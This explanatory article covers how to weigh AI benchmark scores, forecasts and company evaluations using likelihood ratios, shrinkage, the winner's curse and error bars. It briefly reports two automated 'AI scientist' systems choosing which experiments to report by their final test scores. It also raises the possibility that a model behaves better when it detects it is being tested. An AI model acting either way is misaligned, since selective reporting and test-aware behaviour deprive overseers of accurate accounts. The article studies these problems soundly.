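# How to weigh forecasts, benchmark scores and company evaluations of AI

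## What counts as evidence about AI, and what it means to weigh it

Evidence about artificial intelligence is any observation that bears on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or how safe they are. Most of it comes from tests in which researchers give a model (the trained program at the core of a system such as ChatGPT) a set of tasks, grade the answers and publish a score. The rest comes from experiments with people who use AI, surveys, forecasts, and documents that AI companies publish about their own products. Weighing a piece of evidence means deciding how much it should change one's confidence in a particular statement, and sometimes even an impressive score should change it very little.

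A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An *evaluation* is any structured test of an AI system, including benchmarks, safety tests and trials with human users. Some sources use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The guide notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. A *forecast* is a dated statement about a future outcome, usually with a probability or a range.

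### The kinds of evidence

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind of evidence about AI. A typical score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Companies publish these scores when they announce a new model, next to its competitors' scores.

A trend line joins the results of successive models to show a rate of progress. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its chart shows the length of the programming tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this length rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

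In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI. A difference between the groups then probably comes from the AI, because the keen or skilled people could not all choose the same group. Safety researchers run a version called an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI system with people who have only a tool such as internet search.

Surveys of researchers or the public are good evidence of what people believe about AI, but only indirect evidence about the systems. Scored forecasts add a check that surveys lack. After the forecast date, someone grades each prediction against what happened, which gives forecasters a track record.

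Then there are company reports, in which developers describe their own tests and safeguards. Developers have access that nobody else has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, point out that developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and that they keep much of this to themselves. Outside reviews, in which an independent group tests a model or examines a company's evidence, exist partly to narrow that gap. Their independence comes in degrees. METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies and takes no money from the major AI companies, but it does accept free computing credits from them, according to The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*

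### Who relies on it

Under the EU's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe, benchmarks help regulators decide whether a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a status that brings extra obligations for its developer. Benchmarks also help show that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Buyers are a less visible audience for AI evaluations. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Buyers need different things from a test depending on how they will use the model. A firm that screens job applications with AI may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and a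 model can do well at the first and badly at the second.

The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that METR's chart had become an obsession on Wall Street as well as among AI researchers. Yet the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". Measurement was still difficult in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

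Researchers and developers use scores to guide their work, which changes how useful the scores are as evidence. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. A score achieved this way partly reflects the company's effort and budget.

All these people also have to decide how to act, which is separate from weighing the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Two careful readers might agree that a danger has a 10% probability and still respond differently. A regulator might reasonably act at 10% if the harm would be severe, while a company choosing a tool for drafting emails can just run a small trial.

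### Claim, measurement and inference

If a model answers 87% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, that score is a measurement. The claim that the model reasons like a scientist has to be inferred from the score, and the inference can be wrong even when the measurement is correct.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems, so the measurement is 75%. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The paper treats the first conclusion as close to the measurement, because the two kinds of problem share techniques. The second is much further from it, because expert reasoning also takes common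 sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad problems hardly test. The paper calls something that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions, a *criterion*, and something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, a *construct*. The wider the gap between what the testers measured and what someone concludes, the more additional evidence the conclusion needs.

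The olympiad score alone doesn't establish that a system reasons like an expert. The system might well do so, and other evidence might show that it does.

Real announcements have the same structure. Reuel's talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* discusses the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when the company reported a score of 87% on a benchmark called GPQA and labelled it graduate-level reasoning. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel lists three conclusions someone might want to draw from the score: that the model has graduate-level reasoning, that it can write a research paper, and that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts the first because the questions cover only three fields and a model could choose the correct option without reasoning. The homework claim is much easier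 to support, but a pupil also needs an explanation, and the benchmark checks only the answer.

One score can seem to support many claims. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains this using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits several descriptions that predict different things about the next case. For example, a model that does well on a test of legal questions may have a general ability to reason about law, or it may be good at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions all predict the same marks on the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law with citations that the model has to find for itself. Making the test longer with similar questions may not show which description is right.

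Most decisions also depend on a chain of inferences. A model scores well, so people credit it with an ability. They then expect a product built on it to do professional work and human reviewers to catch the remaining errors, and on that basis someone authorises its use. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step can still leave the whole chain unsupported, because the studies may concern different things. One may test the bare model, another a product with a search tool, and a third the work after a lawyer's review. In Reynolds's example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations" (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them. Researchers who had published their plan in advance then tested such tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

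Measurement theorists disagree about where the fault lies in such cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two main positions. One treats validity as a property of the test or its results, and the other as a property of how people interpret and use the score. The second suits a reader of AI news better because it allows the same score to be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. (Construct validity is the problem of whether a test measures the ability it is named after.) Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces checking a claim to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the testers test, and do the two match?

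### Random and systematic error

The measurement can also go wrong in two ways. One is *random error*, the part of a result that comes from chance, such as which questions were on the test or which of several possible answers the model produced. It pushes scores up as often as down, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. Its size also depends on what the score is meant to represent. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the fixed questions are only a sample of that wider set. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which would do better on new questions.

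*Systematic error* pushes results in the same direction every time. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats often let models use shortcuts to reach correct answers, which inflates their scores. Ten thousand questions with the same flaw would inflate the scores just as much as one hundred, and the result would look more precise. Testers will also underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions or too little help in showing what it can do, and a low score is then weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

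### How a likelihood ratio works

Probability theory has a simple rule for how far evidence should move a belief. It uses odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, derive from Bayes' theorem:

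new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do a working chemist's analysis, and the model then scores 85% on a chemistry benchmark. Suppose also that a model with the ability would score that high nine times in ten, and a model without it three times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 3 gives odds of 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%.

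The same 85% score would be weaker evidence if the questions had been online for years and many models had seen them in training. The score would be just as probable as before if the claim were true, but a model without the ability would now reach it three times in four. The ratio would fall to 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, and the probability would rise only from 20% to about 23%. If the score were equally probable either way, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. A ratio below 1 should lower the odds, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains.

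The conclusion also depends on how likely the claim seemed before the evidence arrived. Orloff and Bloom work through a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. Even so, a person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of having the disease. Readers who start very doubtful of a sweeping claim about AI can consistently accept that a result is strong evidence and still think the claim is probably false.

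With AI, people rarely know the two probabilities precisely, and the figures for the chemistry benchmark are invented. It still helps to ask how often the same result would turn up if the claim were false. Occasionally there is data on this. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Those scores therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that a model is safe to ask about one's health.

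Three errors are especially harmful when weighing evidence about AI. The first is trusting a single striking result, which may be due to luck or a quirk of the test. The second is trusting an average of weak evidence, because averaging doesn't remove bias that the results share. The third is trusting selectively published results, because a company that releases only its good scores can show good scores whether or not its claim is true.

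## Why single, averaged and selected results mislead

A likelihood ratio suits a claim that is either true or false, but many questions about AI are about amounts, such as how much better a new model is than the last one. To estimate an amount, the reader takes a weighted average of their initial expectation, called a *prior*, and the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

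### Weighing a surprise against expectations

Suppose each new model from a company has typically scored about 3 percentage points higher on a coding test than the one before it. These gains have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. The company now reports a gain of 12 points. Because the test is short, this figure has a *standard error* of 4 points, which is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain that an unlimited number of similar questions would show.

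Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error. If true gains and measurement errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, weighting each number by its precision gives the best estimate:

best estimate = (3/3² + 12/4²) / (1/3² + 1/4²) ≈ 6.2 points

The measurement has 36% of the total weight, so the estimate moves 36% of the way from the usual gain of 3 points to the reported gain of 12. The result is about 6.2 points, which is about twice the usual gain and half the reported one. Statisticians call this pull towards the expectation *shrinkage*. With a test sixteen times as long, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the same result would give an estimate of 11.1.

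Shrinkage is justified even though the test in the example is unbiased, as likely to come out too low as too high. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a GiveWell essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, makes the case with restaurants. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is surely a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky quotes a beer review site's formula, which in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Applied to the restaurants, that formula gives about 4.0 for the one with three reviews and 4.7 for the one with 200.

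*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives the mathematics. If the same true effect is measured many times, the raw results are right on average. But a reader has only one result and doesn't know the true effect. Across all the true effects that could have produced that result, the raw figure is too extreme on average and the shrunken figure is right.

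This only works if the prior is sensible. If the company's past gains had varied by 6 points instead of 3, the same report would support an estimate of 9.2. A commenter on the forum post *how much do you believe your results* also concluded that the answer is extremely sensitive to how one models true quality and noise. The beer site gave no formal reason for choosing ten extra reviews, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. It is also unclear which average to shrink towards. For a new AI model, it could be the average for the company's earlier releases, for all recent models, or only for those that used a similar training method.

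Very rough estimates should move a reader less as they get more extravagant. If a prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the best estimate after combining them is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.4 when X is 2 and about 0.1 when X is 10. Karnofsky used this to explain why a stranger's threat of unimaginable harm shouldn't persuade anyone to hand over ten dollars. The argument depends on the error growing with the claim, so it gives no reason to dismiss a large, precisely measured effect.

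### The winner's curse

People mostly hear about the highest score or the most surprising experiment. Such a result is probably due partly to luck. An option picked for its high measurement tends to be worse than that measurement suggests, which is called the *winner's curse*.

When three options have exactly equal value and each is measured with a standard error of 1, the best-looking one will on average look 0.85 too good. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that with gaps of 1 between the true values, this overstatement falls to 0.54 and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. With gaps of 3, the overstatement is 0.07 and the best-looking option is the best one 98% of the time. Their original paper gave 0.22 for gaps of 1 because of a simulation error, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly as the gaps widen than they first thought.

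The best score overstates true performance more when it is chosen from more options. The best of ten equally good options scores 1.54 standard errors too high on average. On a 500-question test where models score near 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. Companies sometimes test many variants of a model privately before releasing one. If a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes the best score, it will overstate performance by an average of about 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 2.8 points, assuming each variant's luck is independent. Variants that answer the same questions share some of their luck, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls to about 1.9 points.

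In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributed to the top scores on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the results to account for the smaller number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

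Xu and colleagues compared 173 systems on one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Thirteen systems could plausibly belong to the leading group. The correction is smaller than the 2.8 points in the example above, even though many more systems were compared, because most of the 173 were too weak to come first by luck and all were tested on the same tasks.

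To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The leaders' scores on the two halves differed by 2.4 points on average, and the correction cut this difference to 0.7 points. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so contamination or selective reporting can inflate a score further.

The curse also affects people who tune a single model. A developer might try dozens of prompts on the same questions and report the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that this result conflates: which prompt did best on those questions, and how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying will do on new ones. Buyers usually need to know the second. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one part of the data, score it on another,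 and repeat this over many random splits. In the paper's experiments with eleven models, reporting results this way could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default settings.

Some systems now do the tuning themselves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied a loop in which a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions and picks among them by their scores on a small set of questions. Across nine settings, the top-scoring version kept about as much of its apparent advantage on new questions as a simple model of random noise predicts.

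The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that picking the top scorer may still be a good decision, and that the mistake is believing its score. A buyer who can correct only roughly for luck may still choose the leader, but should expect somewhat worse performance than the score suggests.

The size of the correction depends on how many attempts there were, which a reader often can't see. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write papers on their own. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by how they scored on the final test data, even when earlier checks had gone badly. An automated reviewer detected this and other flaws with 51% accuracy, about chance, when given only the finished papers, and with 74% accuracy when also given the logs and code.

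### Why striking findings are often false

Many studies report whether an effect is *statistically significant*. By the usual convention, this means that a result at least as extreme would occur at most 5% of the time if there were no effect. A team that runs ten independent tests of things with no effect has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one significant result. If the team publishes only that result, it looks like a real discovery.

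Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to whole fields of research. The argument needs the odds that an idea is true before anyone tests it, R, and the *power* of a study, which is the probability that it detects an effect that is really there. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the result in its simplest form:

odds after a significant result = R × power / 0.05

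Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true ones. They also get false alarms from 5% of the 900 false ideas, or 45, so 64% of their findings are true. If the studies are small and have only 20% power, they detect 20 true ideas alongside the same 45 false alarms, so most of the findings are false.

Ioannidis then added bias, the share of null results that researchers turn into findings through flexible analysis or selective reporting. If that share is 10%, the well-powered field above produces 82 true findings and about 130 false ones. Competition also makes findings less reliable when people notice only successes. If ten independent teams test the same idea at 80% power, a report that at least one found an effect has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, compared with 16 for a positive result from a single planned study. Ioannidis concluded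 that findings are less reliable in fashionable fields and where money is at stake. He gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field whose methods were still experimental and where researchers might report only the "best" results.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because its model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. In the example, with 10% bias, even studies that never erred by chance would find 100 true effects and 90 false ones, so no amount of data could raise the share of true findings above 53%. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answered that credibility in the original examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of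 study. The formulas are sound, but "most" depends on assumptions about bias and prior odds that differ between fields. Readers of AI research should therefore use Ioannidis's method without adopting the claim in his title.

If a second team with 80% power also finds the effect, the probability that it is real rises from 64% in the unbiased example to about 97%. A second study adds much less if it shares the first one's flaws. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

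A study can also greatly overestimate a real effect. Suppose an AI tool raises test scores by 2 points, and a small trial measures the gain with a standard error of 2. The trial will reach significance only about 17% of the time, and when it does, the estimated gain will be about 5 points on average. Van Zwet and Cator proved that this exaggeration always grows as power falls. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes it as a known fallacy to think an effect must be strong because a small, noisy study found it significant, since noise may have pushed the result over the threshold.

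### What a null result is worth

Safety tests often aim to find nothing. Suppose testers give a model 100 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. The true failure rate could still be as high as p, where a run of 100 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 uses. Even that rate may not be reassuring for a product with millions of users.

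The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that the trials resemble real use. If the testers miss half the failures, the upper limit doubles to about 6%. If a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, even a million trials without a failure provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

For a test with a yes or no result, the likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability that the test misses a real problem divided by the probability that it correctly finds none. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test for it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test would detect the ability 80% of the time, a null result lowers the reader's probability to 17%. If it would detect the ability only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 46%. A null result is therefore more reassuring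 when someone has shown that the test can catch the problem, for instance by running it on a model known to have it.

### Why averaging helps less than it seems to

The usual remedy for a shaky result is to average it with others. If n judgements have independent errors, each with variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), their average has variance s²/n. A hundred judgements are then ten times as accurate as one. But forecasters read the same news, and benchmarks often copy each other's formats. If the errors of any two judgements have a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

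variance of the average = s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

Enlarging a group reduces the error from individual differences but not the error its members share. If the errors of 100 judgements have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as accurate as that of three independent judgements (0.7/100 + 0.3 = 0.307, and 1/0.307 ≈ 3.3). Another 900 judgements would add almost nothing. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 are equivalent to about seven independent judgements, more than the group of 100. Adding someone who works from different information is therefore usually better than adding more people who share the same information.

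Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judgements share. If twenty multiple-choice benchmarks all reward shortcuts, their average overstates ability by as much as a typical one does.

Some averages give more weight to better evidence, using the same precision weights as in the shrinkage example. This gives the most accurate weighted average if the estimates are independent and their standard errors are correct. But a published standard error normally covers only random error. Suppose three careful trials each find a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 2, and a huge but poorly controlled study finds 10 points with a standard error of 0.5. Precision weighting gives 8.7 points. If the reader allows for a hidden bias of around 5 points in the large study, the average drops to 2.4. The result then depends almost entirely on the size of that allowance, which nobody published, so the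 reader has to judge the study's design before averaging.

Karnofsky proposed weighting whole models of the world this way in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, and commenters on a companion essay, GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), found problems with the idea. Nick Beckstead gave the example of one estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 10 and another of 10,000 with a standard error of 100. Their weighted average is 1,089, which both estimates all but rule out. Karnofsky defended the figure because the first estimate is so much more precise. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued, more convincingly, that when two confident models disagree that badly, one of them is probably wrong, and a number in between hides this.

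Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that adding a slight variation of a model already in the average can change the answer even though it brings hardly any new information. In the same comments, Colin Rust gave a general formula that can in principle correct for this. It uses the correlation between each pair of models, so that near-duplicates share their weight. Karnofsky accepted that the simplified version wrongly assumed independence and so exaggerated how much each extra model adds. People rarely know these correlations for AI evidence and have to guess them.

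### Many weak arguments or one long chain

Karnofsky's companion essay, which is more about arguments than numbers, contrasts two ways of thinking. In *sequence thinking*, a conclusion rests on a single chain of reasoning: A, and B, and C, therefore X. *Cluster thinking* looks at a question from several angles, notes what each implies, and limits the influence of any very uncertain angle, however dramatic its conclusion.

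Karnofsky's main argument against relying on a single chain of reasoning is that one mistake can ruin it. The essay's example is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death. It has ten steps, and Hanson thought each was 50% to 80% likely. If every step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has about an 11% chance. But if one step really has a one in 100,000 chance, or if Hanson left out a necessary step that is just as unlikely, the calculation is worthless. Many arguments about the future of AI also depend on a long series of steps. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and don't let an uncertain one dominate.

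Karnofsky criticizes long chains of reasoning, but he also thinks they are better for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism, and that the world needs more of them. He recommends using sequence thinking to explore and cluster thinking to decide.

The main weakness of cluster thinking, as with averaging, is that it can count arguments from the same source as if they were independent. If a claim starts at 20% and six weak, independent arguments for it each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratios multiply to about 11 and the claim rises to 74%. If all six come from the same source, they count once and the claim rises only to 27%. For example, a press release, three articles based on it, an enthusiastic investor and a friend who read one of the articles amount to roughly one argument that a new model can replace junior accountants. A useful check is to ask what would make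 each argument fail. If one discovery would refute them all, they should count as one.

Other objections in the comments are harder to answer. Helen Toner said that relying on many arguments can look very much like rationalisation, because a person who loses one just moves to the next. Beckstead shared this worry and suggested rechecking the remaining arguments whenever one is badly weakened. Robert Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often but fails badly when it does, because it gives too little weight to the rare consideration that matters far more than the rest. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that following one uncertain argument wherever it leads can also be disastrous. Limiting the weight of an uncertain argument seems reasonable when forming beliefs about AI, but decisions still have to account for the size of the possible harm.

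### The cost of discounting surprises

A reader who shrinks every surprising result toward what they already expected may be the last to notice a real change. This is a serious worry in AI, where forecasters who discounted fast progress have had to revise their forecasts to match events.

The coding test shows when it applies. Suppose a new training method has raised the true gain to 12 points, and three independent testers measure it in turn with fresh questions. Each finds a gain of 12 with a standard error of 4. The table compares three readers who all start out expecting a gain of about 3. The first compares each report with that original expectation and ignores the earlier reports. The second updates the estimate after each report and carries it forward to the next. The third does the same, but also allows from the start a 10% chance that the new model is a break from the past, with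 a gain centred on 12.

| Reports so far | Forgets earlier reports | Carries the estimate forward | Also allows for a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 10.8 |

The objection is right about the first reader, who can explain away any number of surprises one at a time. It is partly right about the second, whose prior treats a large jump as almost impossible. The third reader also shrinks every result but adjusts quickly. The drawback is that this reader would also have moved to 8.3 if the first report had been a fluke. The testers must also be independent and publish whatever they find, since three reports published only because they were high would deserve much less trust.

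Karnofsky admits to having made the sceptic's mistake. The 2014 essay lists ideas, including some views on global catastrophic risks, that Karnofsky at first resisted as naive chains of logic and later came to regard as extremely important. Their supporters had examined the assumptions much more thoroughly than Karnofsky realised. On this account, sceptics should change their minds when further work makes an argument less uncertain, and with AI that work is often easy to do. Using four times as many questions in the original coding test would halve its standard error. If the gain were still 12, the estimate would rise from 6.2 to 9.2 with no change to the prior.

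## Benchmark scores: chance and the way the test is run

A reader can estimate the standard error of most benchmark scores from the score itself and the number of questions. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and an answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of a single answer is then p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides this variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

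standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this gives the standard error of 1.8 points in the earlier example. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 50 questions, it would run from 69% to 91%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brings together this and several related methods for people who test language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the standard error applies to accuracy on the whole pool. But people who build benchmarks usually write or pick the questions themselves, and the standard error doesn't account for any bias in their choices.

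The formula also fails on very short tests. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true error rate could still be up to about 10% under the rule for tests without failures (3 divided by the number of trials). *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals of this kind are unreliable for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer.

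### Comparing two models

Suppose one model scores 80% on the 500 questions and another scores 84%. If their errors were independent, their variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The gap would have to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant, so 4 points would not be enough.

But both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for everyone. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question cancels much of this shared difficulty. If r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions, then:

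standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the gap needs to be only about 3.5 points, so the 4-point lead is now significant. This *paired* comparison requires no extra testing, but it does require each model's result on every question, or at least the correlation, and a table of overall scores includes neither.

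Miller shows how much this matters with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought.

| Test | Questions | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, and by wider margins. Yet the only lead that chance can't easily explain is Galleon's on MATH.

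A test can also miss a real difference. If the true gap between two models is exactly 3.5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5 points in the paired example. Miller uses the same calculation to estimate how many questions a test needs. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Several of the best-known benchmarks are much shorter. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, has 198 questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard way to report which gaps a given benchmark can distinguish from noise.

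### Asking the same question again

Models often give different answers to the same question, so a wrong answer may mean that the question is too hard or that the model was unlucky. The standard error formula covers chance in both the choice of questions and the model's answers, but testers can reduce the second by asking each question several times and averaging. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. On a test of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

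Chance considerably affects the score from a single run of an *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, instructions and repeated attempts). A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on single runs, and some of these are probably noise.

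Setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero doesn't stop its scores from varying between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### Questions that come in groups

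Some tests ask many questions about the same text. A model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for the correlation between results within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary figure of 0.44. The test was therefore as precise as one with roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

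This correction needs a good number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* points out that clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few groups, and that some benchmarks take their problems from only two to ten sources. If all the problems come from one source, no calculation on those problems alone can show how a model would do on problems from other sources. The paper proposes estimating the variation between sources from other data.

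### Ranking many models at once

Each comparison on a leaderboard is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair at the usual 5% significance threshold produced at least one false winner 19% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to about 4%.

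Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. A difference that close to the cutoff is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

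*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a free software library that automates these calculations, applied them to a published table of MMLU scores for nine models from 2024. MMLU has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though each would have been significant as a single comparison.

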